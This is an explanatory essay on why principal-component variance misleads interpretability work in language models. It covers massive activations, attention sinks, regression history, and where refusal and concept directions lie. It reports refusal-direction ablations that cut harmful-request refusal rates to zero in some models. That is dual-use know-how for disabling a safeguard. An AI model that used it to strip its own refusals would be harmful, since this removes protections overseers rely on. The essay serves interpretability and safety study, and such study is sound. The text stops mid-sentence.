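# Why variance explained is a poor guide to where safety-relevant signal lies in a language model's activations

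## What variance explained measures and what it leaves out

Variance explained measures how much of the spread in a dataset a simpler description captures. It is central to research on the internals of language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models convert text into long lists of numbers and transform them layer by layer to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Some of those numbers bear on behaviour that matters for safety, such as whether the model will refuse a harmful request, answer deceptively, or treat a conversation as a test. To find them, researchers have to decide where to look in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and they often start where the numbers vary most.

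Using variance as a guide to importance is a well-established practice in statistics, and it often works. It can also fail badly, because nothing in the definition of variance connects how much a quantity varies to how much depends on it.

### Activations, directions and principal components

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of d numbers called an activation. The value of d is 768 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and 4,096 in the larger Mistral 7B. The safety-relevant signal is the part of an activation that reveals or controls behaviour such as refusal or deception.

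*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes a language model's computation as a running sum. Each layer takes the current vector at a token position and adds to it the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which works on one position at a time.

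new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, anything large that an early layer writes stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it.

Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out its d axes, so in principle a concept may lie along any direction. A direction is a unit vector v, and the coordinate of an activation h along it is the inner product vᵀh. If refusal corresponds to the direction v, this coordinate measures how strongly h points towards refusal.

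Now take activations from many tokens, with mean μ. Their covariance matrix is the d-by-d matrix

S = E[(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ]

where E stands for the average over tokens. The coordinate on v differs from its own mean by vᵀ(h − μ), so squaring and averaging gives the variance along v as vᵀSv. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the v that makes this number largest, then the best direction perpendicular to that one, and so on until it has d of them. These principal components, or PCs, are the eigenvectors of S, numbered from the largest variance down. de Lima (2025), in *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus*, sets out the standard facts: the variance along each component equals its eigenvalue λ, coordinates on different components are uncorrelated, and the first k components capture the share (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) of the total.

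The procedure uses only the model's activations, not its output or any label that a researcher might care about.

### Variance explained as a score

The share of variance in the first k components is one case of a more general score. Suppose some method replaces each activation x with a reconstruction x̂. PCA with k components does this, and so does a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few learned directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, as

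FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

with x̄ the mean activation. Variance explained is one minus this. A method that returns the mean every time scores zero, and a perfect copy scores one.

The denominator of variance explained subtracts the mean activation, a step that is easy to overlook. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), a paper on how activations persist over a text, reports an "explained variance" for its autoencoders but notes that the activations in the formula are not centred, so the figure is a share of squared length. That can differ greatly from the share of variance. If the mean activation has squared length 900 and the variance around it totals 100, a reconstruction that returns only the mean recovers 90% of the squared length and none of the variance.

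Even with proper centring, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is an average of the unexplained fraction along each component, weighted by that component's share of the variance, as Delisle and Tan point out. This is because squared error adds up across perpendicular directions. If a component has a thousandth of the variance, a reconstruction can lose it completely and variance explained falls by only a tenth of a percentage point.

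### Variance, readability and effect

People who work with activations often conflate the answers to three questions about a direction: how much activations vary along it, whether an observer can read a label from the coordinate along it, and whether changing that coordinate changes the model's behavior.

The covariance matrix describes how much activations vary along each direction. To test whether a label (true or false statement, honest or deceptive answer) can be read from activations, researchers fit a linear probe, a linear model that predicts the label from them. A simpler alternative is the mean-difference direction, the average activation on one class of inputs minus the average on the other. Researchers usually score both by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; chance is 0.5. To test whether a direction affects the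 output, researchers add a vector to the activations while the model runs (steering) or remove a direction from them (ablation), then measure how the output changes. The model's sensitivity to a direction is the amount of change in output per unit of movement along it.

The variance along a direction is only loosely tied to how readable the direction is or how much effect it has on the model. If the coordinate on some direction shrinks by a factor of a thousand, signal and noise alike, the variance along it falls by a factor of a million, which would drop the direction from near the top of a PCA ranking to near the bottom. Yet a probe with a weight a thousand times larger makes the same predictions as before, provided that nothing in its training penalises large weights. A later layer of the model can also use larger weights to preserve the direction's effect.

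*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, ranks claims about a feature on a six-level scale. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. In the survey's comparison of metrics, explained variance measures the share of activation variance that a reconstruction recovers, but not whether the recovered directions affect the model's behaviour.

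Being able to read a direction with a probe also doesn't show how that direction affects the model's output. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stretch of training in which a model's accuracy on a two-way choice between names falls below chance. At the position of a name in the text, the researchers found a direction that encodes whether the name has appeared before. Subtracting this direction once lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting four times the direction lowered it to 0.230. If the direction had caused the errors, accuracy should have risen. The direction did affect accuracy, but the fact that a probe could read it gave no indication of whether removing it would help or hurt. The researchers used other interventions to trace the errors to a copying mechanism.

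### Variance times squared slope

The relation between variance and effect has a simple exact form when the output depends linearly on the activation. Let y be some output of interest, say the log-odds that the model refuses, and let zᵢ be the coordinate on the i-th principal component. Write

y = c + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + … + g_d z_d

where the slope gᵢ is the sensitivity of y to movement along component i. The coordinates are uncorrelated, so their contributions to the variance of y simply add:

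Var(y) = λ₁g₁² + λ₂g₂² + … + λ_d g_d²

Each component contributes its variance, λ, times the square of its slope, g. Ranking components by variance accounts for differences in λ but in effect treats every g as equal.

Suppose activations vary along only two directions, A and B. They vary a thousand times more along A, but the output is three hundred times more sensitive to changes along B.

| Direction | Variance | Share of activation variance | Slope | Variance × slope² | Share of output variance |
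| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.1% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.9 | 98.9% |

A method that copies A perfectly and replaces B with its average explains 99.9% of the variance but loses nearly all the variation in the output.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) applies the same idea to compression. It expresses importance as variance times sensitivity, and PCA measures only the variance. (For the variance of an output, the sensitivity must be squared.) Salfati kept only the top components of GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity, a score for next-token prediction where lower is better. The intact model scored 47. Keeping eight components, with about 95% of the variance, gave a perplexity of 3,441, and keeping 64, with about 99%, gave 524. With 256 components and 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145, about three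 times the baseline. The gap is very large, although errors presumably compound when a projection applies across several blocks, so a single projection might do less harm.

Salfati's explanation of the gap is less convincing than the measurement. Small random nudges suggested that sensitivity, averaged over tokens, is about the same along all 768 directions, and Salfati infers that importance must be spread broadly. But if importance is variance times sensitivity, and sensitivity is roughly constant, importance should be about as concentrated as variance. Sensitivity may differ greatly between tokens in ways the average doesn't show, or multiplying the two may be too simple a rule for such a nonlinear network.

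The product λg² measures how much a direction contributes to the differences in output across a given body of text. This limits its use for safety work in particular, because steering can move activations outside the range seen in that text. If activations never move along a direction in ordinary use, its variance λ is zero and so is its contribution, but a researcher who pushes activations along it may still change the model's behaviour a great deal. The effect of an intervention depends on the slope g, and variance is mainly relevant as a measure of how unusual the push is.

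### Why a rare behaviour adds almost no variance

Safety-relevant behaviour also stays out of the top components because most of it is rare. Deception and outright refusal make up a small part of what a model produces on ordinary text.

Let a fraction p of activations come from the rarer class, for instance deceptive answers, and let D be the distance between the means of the two classes. Look along the direction that joins the means. The overall mean sits at a distance pD from the mean of the common class and (1 − p)D from the mean of the rare one. The variance that the difference between classes adds is then

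p · [(1 − p)D]² + (1 − p) · [pD]² = p(1 − p)D²

With D = 4, that comes to 4 when the classes are of equal size and about 0.016 when p = 0.001.

The total variance along the direction also includes the spread within each class. If that spread has variance 1, the class difference supplies 80% of the variance along the direction in the balanced data, where half the examples show the behaviour, but less than 2% in the ordinary data, where one in a thousand does. PCA on the ordinary data would barely distinguish this direction from any other with a variance of about 1. But if both classes follow a normal distribution, the coordinate separates them with an AUROC of about 0.998 regardless of prevalence.

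The variance along a deception direction depends partly on the dataset. A researcher who builds a balanced set of honest and deceptive answers raises the contribution of the class difference 250-fold without changing the model. Even then, that contribution may be small compared with that of everything else that varies in the text. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe learned a direction for telling true statements from false ones at layer 25, using data from the tasks under study. That direction accounted for 1.01% of the activation variance on one task and 0.67% on another. The largest-variance direction perpendicular to it accounted for 32.56% and 35.95%, respectively.

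### The same dispute in regression

Statisticians had this argument decades earlier, over principal component regression. That method replaces a set of predictors with their principal components and, in common practice, keeps only the few with the highest variance to predict a response. Mosteller and Tukey defended the practice by arguing that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean", so low-variance components were unlikely to matter. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, replied with four cases in which they did matter. In a chemical engineering problem with nine predictors, the eighth component was important despite holding 0.06% of the variance. In a study of when the Indian monsoon begins, the lowest-variance component of ten was the third most useful predictor.

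Jolliffe's clearest example is predicting the height of the cloud base at an airport. Surface temperature and dewpoint (the temperature at which the surface air would be saturated) tend to rise and fall together, so their sum varies a lot and their difference varies little. But the difference measures humidity, which affects the height of the clouds. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, the last principal component was roughly this difference, and it was easily the best predictor of cloud-base height even though it held only 0.4% of the variance.

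Cases like these prove that the rule can fail, but they don't show how often it does. In *On Principal Components and Regression*, Artemiou and Li (2009) studied why the leading components so often predict the response when there seems to be no logical reason for it. They assumed that the covariance matrix is random, with no link between the size of an eigenvalue and the orientation of its eigenvector, and that the slopes relating the predictors to the response are drawn independently of that matrix. They proved that, under these assumptions, a higher-ranked component is more likely than not to correlate more strongly with the response than a lower-ranked one.

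The reason is the formula of variance times squared slope. The squared correlation between the response and component i is λᵢgᵢ² divided by the variance of the response, so component i beats component j whenever the ratio of slopes |gⱼ/gᵢ| is smaller than √(λᵢ/λⱼ). If the slopes have no preferred direction, the chance of that is

(2/π) · arctan √(λᵢ/λⱼ)

a result that Jones and Artemiou (2018), in *On principal components regression with Hilbertian predictors*, credit to the statistician Ni. With equal variances it gives 50%. With a variance ratio of 4 it gives 70%, and with the ratio of 1,000 between directions A and B it gives 98%. Someone who knew only the two variances would be right to bet on A at nearly fifty to one, and would lose. Jones and Artemiou also cite a result of Hall and Yang in the same spirit: for a linear model, taking the components in order of variance minimises the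 worst error possible at each step. With no other information, then, variance is the sensible thing to rank by.

The case depends on the slopes being independent of the variances, which is doubtful in a language model. Training shapes both the spread of the activations and the weights that later layers apply to them. Variance is also known to come from sources that have little to do with the content of the text, such as massive activations. These are extremely large values that appear in a few coordinates at a few token positions and stay nearly the same whatever the input.

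Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, in effect tested the assumption that slopes and variances are unrelated. Quemy pushed GPT-2's final-layer activations by the same distance along different directions and measured how far the predicted distribution over next tokens moved. Under that assumption, the top principal components should have moved it about as far as random directions did. Random directions moved it by 0.56 nats (a unit of divergence between distributions) on average, and the top eight components by 0.12. This result is less decisive than it sounds because divergence grows roughly with the square of a small push. The top components' slopes are therefore about half those of random directions, which on its own could not cancel a very large advantage in variance.

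Deletion experiments provide better evidence. Two directions hold 90% of the variance in that layer, but when Quemy removed all variation along them while keeping the mean, the model's predictions on a held-out passage were no worse. Keeping only the top 32 components raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269.

In the same experiments, variance spreads over hundreds of directions in the final layers of two other open models, Pythia-70m and Qwen2.5. Ranking directions by variance worked about as well in those layers as ranking them by their measured effect on the output scores. Keeping the 32 directions with the most variance gave a perplexity of 276 in Pythia and 183 in Qwen2.5, compared with 285 and 189 for the 32 with the largest effect. Both sets predict much worse than the intact models, which have perplexities of 50.4 and 13.2. In the middle layer of the same Qwen model, though, a single direction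 holds at least 90% of the variance, much as in GPT-2.

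## What the largest principal components of a language model contain

In the middle layers of most language models, one direction holds most of the variance but carries little information about what the text says. Massive activations are the main reason. Training also has a milder effect, because networks tend to give more variance to features that are simple or learned early than to complex features they compute just as well.

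### How a massive activation forms

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through the Llama and Qwen model families. One or two feed-forward modules near the start of the network usually add the extreme values. These values persist because layers only add to the residual stream, and the middle layers' additions to the same coordinates are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end, one or a few modules cancel the extreme values by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

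The feed-forward modules in these models can produce such large numbers because they multiply two linear readings of their input. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found a few coordinates k where, for the tokens that develop massive activations, the module's output is approximately

output in coordinate k ≈ aₖ(sᵀu)²

Here u is the module's input after rescaling, aₖ is a very large gain, and s is a direction that is nearly the same for all of these coordinates. A token whose u points along s therefore activates them all together, in proportions fixed by the gains.

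The first token of a text almost always points along s. It has no earlier positions to attend to, so the attention module applies the same linear map to it in every text, and that map turns it towards s. In each of the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can behave the same way, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves. The details differ between models. In Mistral-7B, *House of Cards* (2024) reports massive activations at the start-of-text marker if the text begins with one, and otherwise at the first full stop rather than the first token.

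### What attention sinks do with it

The model rescales each activation to a standard length before passing it to a module. If a few coordinates are enormous, rescaling shrinks all the others almost to zero, so the next module receives nearly the same input for every token with massive activations.

Attention heads, the parallel units within an attention module, use this. A head scores how well the current token matches each position it can attend to, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. That weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is useful, and a token that looks the same in every text is a convenient default. Tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning are called attention sinks.

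Researchers have proposed several functions for attention sinks. Sun and colleagues find that sinks bias some attention heads towards nearby text. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop information from different tokens mixing too much as it passes through the layers.

Researchers also disagree about whether sinks need massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) treats sinks as a consequence of massive activations because sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations begin. But Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that an extra rescaling step at the output of each module cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while sinks remained almost as common. Perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. So sinks usually arise through massive activations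 in standard architectures, but they can also arise in other ways.

Variance grows with the square of distance from the mean. If massive activations were equally common in both models, they would contribute about fifty times less variance in the modified one, which predicts text at least as well. So the size of the top component can depend heavily on where the designers put a rescaling step.

### Why one component takes most of the variance

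Massive activations have nearly constant values, but they can dominate the variance because only a few tokens have them. The gap between those tokens and the rest adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance, just as it did for rare deceptive answers, but here the distance D is so large that the term is large even though p is small. If 1% of tokens sit 1,000 units from the others, and everything else in the activations has a total variance of 300, the gap contributes 9,900, or 97% of the total, along a single direction.

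Real models look much like this. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance at the middle layer of several models on Wikipedia text, then recomputed the components leaving out the first position of each passage.

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first position excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
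| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

Dropping the first token, a common precaution, solves the problem in GPT-2 and Llama but does almost nothing in Qwen, where massive activations also occur later in the text. Removing tokens with unusually large activation norms can work in such cases. When Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens whose norms were more than five times the median in the related Qwen3-8B, PC1's share of the variance at layer 7 fell from 99.7% to 2.9%.

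Small choices in preparing the text can have effects just as large. Gemma-2-2B normally receives a start-of-text marker, and without it PC1 holds only 8.8% of the variance. In Llama, by contrast, PC1 holds 98.2% without the marker. It still holds 91.3% after the first position is dropped, presumably because massive activations move to later tokens, much as they do in Mistral.

PC1's share of the variance also falls as passages get longer. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounted for 87.6% of the variance in passages of 128 tokens, 66.6% in passages of 512 and 33.0% in passages of about 2,000. Each fourfold increase in length reduced the ratio of PC1's variance to all other variance by a factor of about four. The formula predicts this if massive activations occur a fixed number of times per passage, since they then make up a smaller share of the activations in a longer passage.

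PC1's share of the variance also follows the life cycle that Sun and colleagues describe. In Pythia-160M, it is 5% in the embeddings that enter the first layer, 21% after the second layer and 93% after the fourth. It stays above 87% until the ninth layer, then falls to 6% after the final rescaling. In randomly initialised copies, it never rises much above 5%. In Pythia-1.4B, it falls from 93% in the middle layer to 11% in the last. A statement such as "the top component explains 95% of the variance" therefore means little without the layer, the passage length and the treatment of special tokens.

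### What the top component reveals about a text

In Pythia-1.4B, an activation's coordinate on PC1 correlates with the activation's length at above 0.999. To find out what else PC1 contains, Delisle and Tan trained regressions on PC1 alone and on the activation with PC1 removed. Across eight models, PC1 alone accounted for at most 1.4% of the variation in how common the current token is, while the rest of the activation accounted for 92% to 94%. For the model's uncertainty about the next token, the figures were 2% to 6% for PC1 and 60% to 78% for the rest.

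Text classification gave a similar result. Delisle and Tan averaged accuracy over four tasks on sentiment, news topics and emotions. Probes on PC1 alone scored 38% to 40%, not far above the about 35% expected from random guessing. Probes on the full activation scored 79% to 86%, and removing PC1 changed those scores by less than 0.2 percentage points.

One exception is PC1 in Llama-3.1-8B, which alone explains 32% of the variation in how surprising the next token is, more than the rest of the activation does. This is probably because PC1 marks the start of the text, where the next token is especially hard to guess. That information is useful, but it concerns a token's position rather than the meaning of the passage.

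### Why removing it can break the model

A component that carries little information about the text may still be essential to the model. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment that set LLaMA2's massive activations to zero where they first appear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text became infinite in the 7B model and reached 5,729 in the 13B model. Setting the same values to their averages instead left perplexity practically unchanged, at 5.47 and 4.88, so the models depend on these values being present but hardly at all on how they vary.

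Delisle and Tan found a similar pattern for PC1 at the middle layer. They replaced its coordinate at every token, first with a single overall average and then with a separate average for each position. The perplexities below are converted from their reported losses.

| Model | Unedited | Overall average | Average for each position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 51 | 113 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 100 | 13 |
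| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13 | 4,640 | 85 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, a token's position alone determines everything the model uses from the first principal component (PC1). Almost all of PC1's variance is between positions within a text rather than between texts. Whether a model refuses a request depends on differences between texts, so this positional variance could be huge and still contribute nothing to the decision. In Qwen, position alone does not determine what the model uses from PC1, probably because the later massive activations occur at different positions in different passages.

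The damage seems to happen in the layers that use the sink. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the output of the second feed-forward module in Llama, perplexity rose from 13 to about 55,000. Restoring the correct PC1 coordinate at the middle layer lowered it only to about 50,000, so most of the harm had occurred before that layer. This may also explain why Quemy could remove the variation along GPT-2's two largest directions at the final layer without hurting its predictions, since no attention follows that layer to use the sink.

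Not every model depends on PC1 this heavily. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) questions the claim that suppressing massive activations always harms a model. In Gemma-2-2B, replacing PC1 with its overall average raised perplexity only from 20 to 24.

### Simple and early-learned features take more variance

Massive activations can't be the whole explanation, because variance is a poor guide to importance even in networks without attention. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using tasks where they knew exactly what the network had to compute. They trained a small four-layer network to give two answers about strings of 32 binary digits. The easy answer was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd or even. The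 two answers were statistically independent, and the network gave both with perfect accuracy on new examples.

The researchers then examined the last layer before the output, where the network only has to apply a linear function to get each yes-or-no answer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, reports that the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the activation variance there and the hard one for around 5%. On a plot of the top two principal components, the activations form two clean clusters, split by the easy answer, and the hard answer has no visible influence. Someone who studied only that plot would miss the hard answer, even though the network computes both equally well.

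The network's output weights can make up for this imbalance. If the hard answer has a tenth of the variance, its slope only has to be about 3.2 times as steep.

Learning order explains part of the gap. The network learns the easy answer almost immediately, but the variance devoted to it keeps growing long afterwards, and grows fastest while the network is learning the hard answer. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard answer first, the gap narrowed, but the easy answer still accounted for more of the variance.

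The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute the hard answer from many different intermediate quantities, which spread the answer's variance over more directions. The gap disappeared when the hard answer was trained first and the measure also included variance linked to any pattern of the four relevant digits.

Similar biases appeared in transformers and image networks. Features that were more common in the training data accounted for more variance, as did those that a transformer had to output earlier, although some combinations of architecture and task weakened or reversed the effect. A four-layer network is much simpler than a language model, so these results may not carry over. If they do, safety-relevant features should tend to have low variance, because refusal training usually comes after a model has learned most of what it knows about language, and whether an answer is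 deceptive is a more complex property than what language it is in.

The experiments also don't show that low-variance directions are the important ones. According to the 2025 follow-up, the easy feature does affect the network's behaviour, and many low-variance components are noise. The network has only two outputs, so at most two dimensions of its last layer can affect them.

### When a high-variance coordinate carries the answer

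Some evidence favours ranking by variance. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) studied outlier dimensions, defined as coordinates with at least five times the average variance. They fine-tuned eight small language models on five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then tried to do each task by applying a threshold to the highest-variance coordinate alone.

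In GPT-2 this worked nearly as well as the whole model, with an average accuracy of 79.7% against 81.9%. It worked much less well in BERT (69.4% against 83.6%) and RoBERTa (71.2% against 88.2%), though other outlier dimensions in those models often did better. On one task, the coordinate with the fifth-largest variance in BERT lost only 0.56% of the full model's accuracy. Across coordinates, variance and accuracy were strongly correlated.

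These results are compatible with the finding that PC1 alone is almost useless for classifying text. Delisle and Tan worked with models trained only to predict text in general, while Rudman and colleagues had just trained theirs to produce one particular label. When a model only has to output a yes-or-no answer, that answer can be expected to take up much of the variance near the output, whereas a general-purpose assistant has thousands of other things to represent. Rudman and colleagues leave open why the effect is so much stronger in some models than in others.

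### What is lost when only the top components remain

Massive activations help explain why GPT-2's perplexity rose so steeply when Salfati kept only eight components, which held about 95% of the variance. After block 3, two of the 768 directions hold 90% of the variance, so reaching 95% requires very little beyond those two.

Total variance explained can be high even when most of the content variance is lost. In a PCA test, Delisle and Tan kept PC1 and the next 64 components at GPT-2's middle layer. Together these explain about 98% of the total variance but only 46% of the content variance, which is what remains after PC1 is removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same number of components captures about 31% of the content variance. Counting PC1 in the total also inflates the scores of sparse autoencoders.

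Salfati also used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to compare the top principal components with the directions that best predict the model's later state. CCA finds the directions in one set of data that correlate most strongly with directions in another. In Mistral 7B, the 128 directions at block 15 that best predicted the output of block 31, the last block, overlapped by only 4% with the top 128 principal components. At every size tested, the CCA directions also predicted the final block's output 23% better than the principal components did.

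The 4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two random sets of 128 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3%, so the result suggests that the two rankings are unrelated, not opposed. Some of this follows from the method, because correlation ignores how much a direction varies. Salfati's calibration set also had only 8,192 tokens, two for each dimension. With so little data, CCA can find strong correlations in noise, and directions fitted to noise would overlap with the principal components at about the chance rate. The perplexity test is better evidence because it measures what the model can still do.

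*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) shows in more detail what individual components do, though in a much smaller network. Hawes and Nolan trained a simulated agent to move along a track and stop in a reward zone. On half the trials, no cue marked the zone, so the agent had to work out its position from its own speed. Hawes and Nolan then clamped principal components one at a time, fixing each component's value while the network ran.

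The sixth component held 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it cut performance on uncued trials by 93%, even though the agent's position remained easy to decode from the network's activity. A component that looks dispensable on familiar inputs may also matter on new ones. The third component seemed unimportant until the researchers changed the range of speeds, and the agent needed 15 components to succeed on over 99% of ordinary trials but more than 35 when the speeds were unfamiliar.

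The agent also needed the network's first, second and fourth principal components, and the first two varied with its position on the track. The agent never stopped when Hawes and Nolan clamped those two at values corresponding to places far from the reward, but it stopped all along the track when they used values for a place at or just before the reward zone.

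## How much variance lies along refusal and concept directions

Two 2026 studies, one of refusal and one of simple concepts such as gender and tense, seem to confirm the low variance that Lampinen and colleagues' results would predict. Yet in many published plots, harmful and harmless prompts separate along the first two principal components, which have the highest variance. Much of this conflict comes from differences in which inputs each study included and what it compared them with.

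### Where the refusal direction ranks

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studies four open chat models, mainly OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developer also releases earlier training checkpoints. The refusal direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers. The activations come from layer 16 of 32, at the decision token, a formatting token just before the model's answer.

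Reblitz-Richardson then ranked the variance along this direction against that along random directions, and did the same for several other directions. The refusal precursor in the table is the difference between the base model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, before any chat training. The moral directions separate morally loaded texts from neutral ones in three datasets, and the persona direction separates texts in an assistant's voice from texts in a neutral voice.

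| Direction | Token position | Variance percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal, chat model | Decision token | 0.0 |
| Refusal precursor, base model | Decision token | 37.4 |
| Three moral directions, chat model | Average over the text | 59, 36 and 16 |
| Persona, chat model | Average over the text | 13 |

Reblitz-Richardson describes the moral and persona directions as having ordinary to high variance. This overstates the variance of those at percentiles 16 and 13, though only the refusal direction is at the very bottom.

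The base model's precursor is mostly a different direction from the chat model's refusal direction. Their cosine is 0.155, while identical directions would score 1 and unrelated ones typically about 0.012. Estimates from separate halves of the prompts agree closely, so noise can't explain the low figure. Chat training built a largely new direction that ranks lower, so the drop from percentile 37.4 to 0.0 doesn't show one direction losing variance.

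### What percentile zero means

The meaning of the percentile depends on which random directions are used for comparison. The paper's main text describes a ranking among the dimensions of the residual stream, but its appendix specifies covariance-matched random directions. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) defines these as draws from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations. Such draws point mostly where the activations vary a lot, so they are a much tougher comparison than directions chosen uniformly from the whole space.

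The participation ratio shows how much tougher. It estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

The participation ratio (PR) equals the number of dimensions, d, if every direction has the same variance, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. A covariance-matched direction holds, on average, roughly 1/PR of the total variance. Reblitz-Richardson measured a PR of 14.7 at OLMo's decision token, so if the ranking used activations from that token, a typical covariance-matched direction held about 7% of the variance. The average direction in OLMo's 4,096-dimensional space holds 0.024%. The refusal direction could therefore hold a hundred times the average, or about 2.4%, and probably still rank last.

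Percentile zero shows that refusal is not among the few directions that dominate the decision token, but refusal may not lie in a part of the space with especially low variance. The moral directions also had an easier comparison, because PR is at least 40 at the positions where Reblitz-Richardson measured them, so a typical comparison direction there holds at most 2.5% of the variance. The precursor is a fairer comparison for refusal because it comes from the same token, though Reblitz-Richardson did not measure PR in the base model.

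Massive activations can make this kind of ranking almost meaningless. When one coordinate dominates the covariance, nearly every covariance-matched direction points along it, and almost any other direction ranks low. This doesn't affect OLMo, whose largest coordinate has only 0.2% of the variance at the decision token, but it may affect GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Reblitz-Richardson reports that GPT-OSS-20B's refusal signal is in the lowest tenth at all four positions examined, but in a sample of the model's activations on the text of requests, one coordinate held 70% of the variance.

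There is also a gap in the description of the method: Reblitz-Richardson does not specify which texts supplied the activations for the ranking.

### What the model represents and what refusal uses

Linear probes identified moral content from OLMo's activations with 100% accuracy at every training checkpoint tested, but the model's representation of moral content might not affect whether it refuses.

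Reblitz-Richardson separated the two with interchange interventions, which replace one component of an activation with its value on another input. The inputs were pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's money honestly. Swapping the whole activation between the two requests gave the full effect on two coordinates at the decision token, one along the refusal direction and the other along a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments.

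Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the swap using only the top k principal components of the differences between paired moral and neutral texts. The table gives the share of the full effect that each restricted swap reproduced.

| Components swapped | Effect on refusal coordinate | Effect on judgment coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

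Swapping more moral components keeps changing the model's moral judgment, so the swapped content does reach later computation, but refusal stops changing after three components. A single harmfulness direction reproduces 0.33 of the effect on refusal, about as much as any of the larger sets, while random directions reproduce almost none. About three quarters of what moves the refusal coordinate lies outside all 16 moral components.

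Swapping the top component, shown in the first row, changes almost nothing, although it has the most variance of any direction in the moral contrast and captures 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral texts. Anyone looking for a direction that tells the two apart would choose it.

The evidence for the plateau is decent but not conclusive. The refusal figures pool 42 pairs, and the 95% interval at 16 components runs from 0.13 to 0.41, well below the 0.66 for judgment. But when the difference between refusal and judgment was tested directly, the interval included zero. The result also doesn't hold for every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 12, the moral components reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, so refusal in that model seems to draw broadly on moral content. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, with too few pairs to settle the question.

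These swaps measure movement along the refusal direction, so to test whether the models refuse, Reblitz-Richardson ran two kinds of ablation. The first edited the weights of one layer so that its modules could no longer write along the refusal direction. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo and from 100% to zero in Qwen, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama.

The second ablation removed the direction from OLMo's activations at layer 16, where it ranked at percentile zero. Refusals rose from 62% to 78%. Of 100 harmful requests, the model newly refused 33 and newly answered 17. Removing any of five random directions changed no decisions. The refusal direction therefore matters at that layer, although removing it there doesn't simply switch refusal off. This kind of ablation sets the coordinate to zero instead of its average, so some of the effect may come from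 the direction's average value rather than its variance. The choice between zero and the average mattered greatly for massive activations.

### Concept directions in 17 models

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, looked for a general pattern across 17 models and 27 concepts. Each concept is a set of word pairs, such as male and female nouns, countries and their capitals, verbs and their past tenses, or English words and their French translations. They fed each model the words one at a time and, for each concept, averaged the differences in final-layer activations between the two words in each pair.

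They compared the resulting directions with the spectrum of the unembedding matrix, which contains one output vector γ(w) for each token w in the vocabulary. A model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its final activation with that token's output vector. Acharya and colleagues computed the matrix

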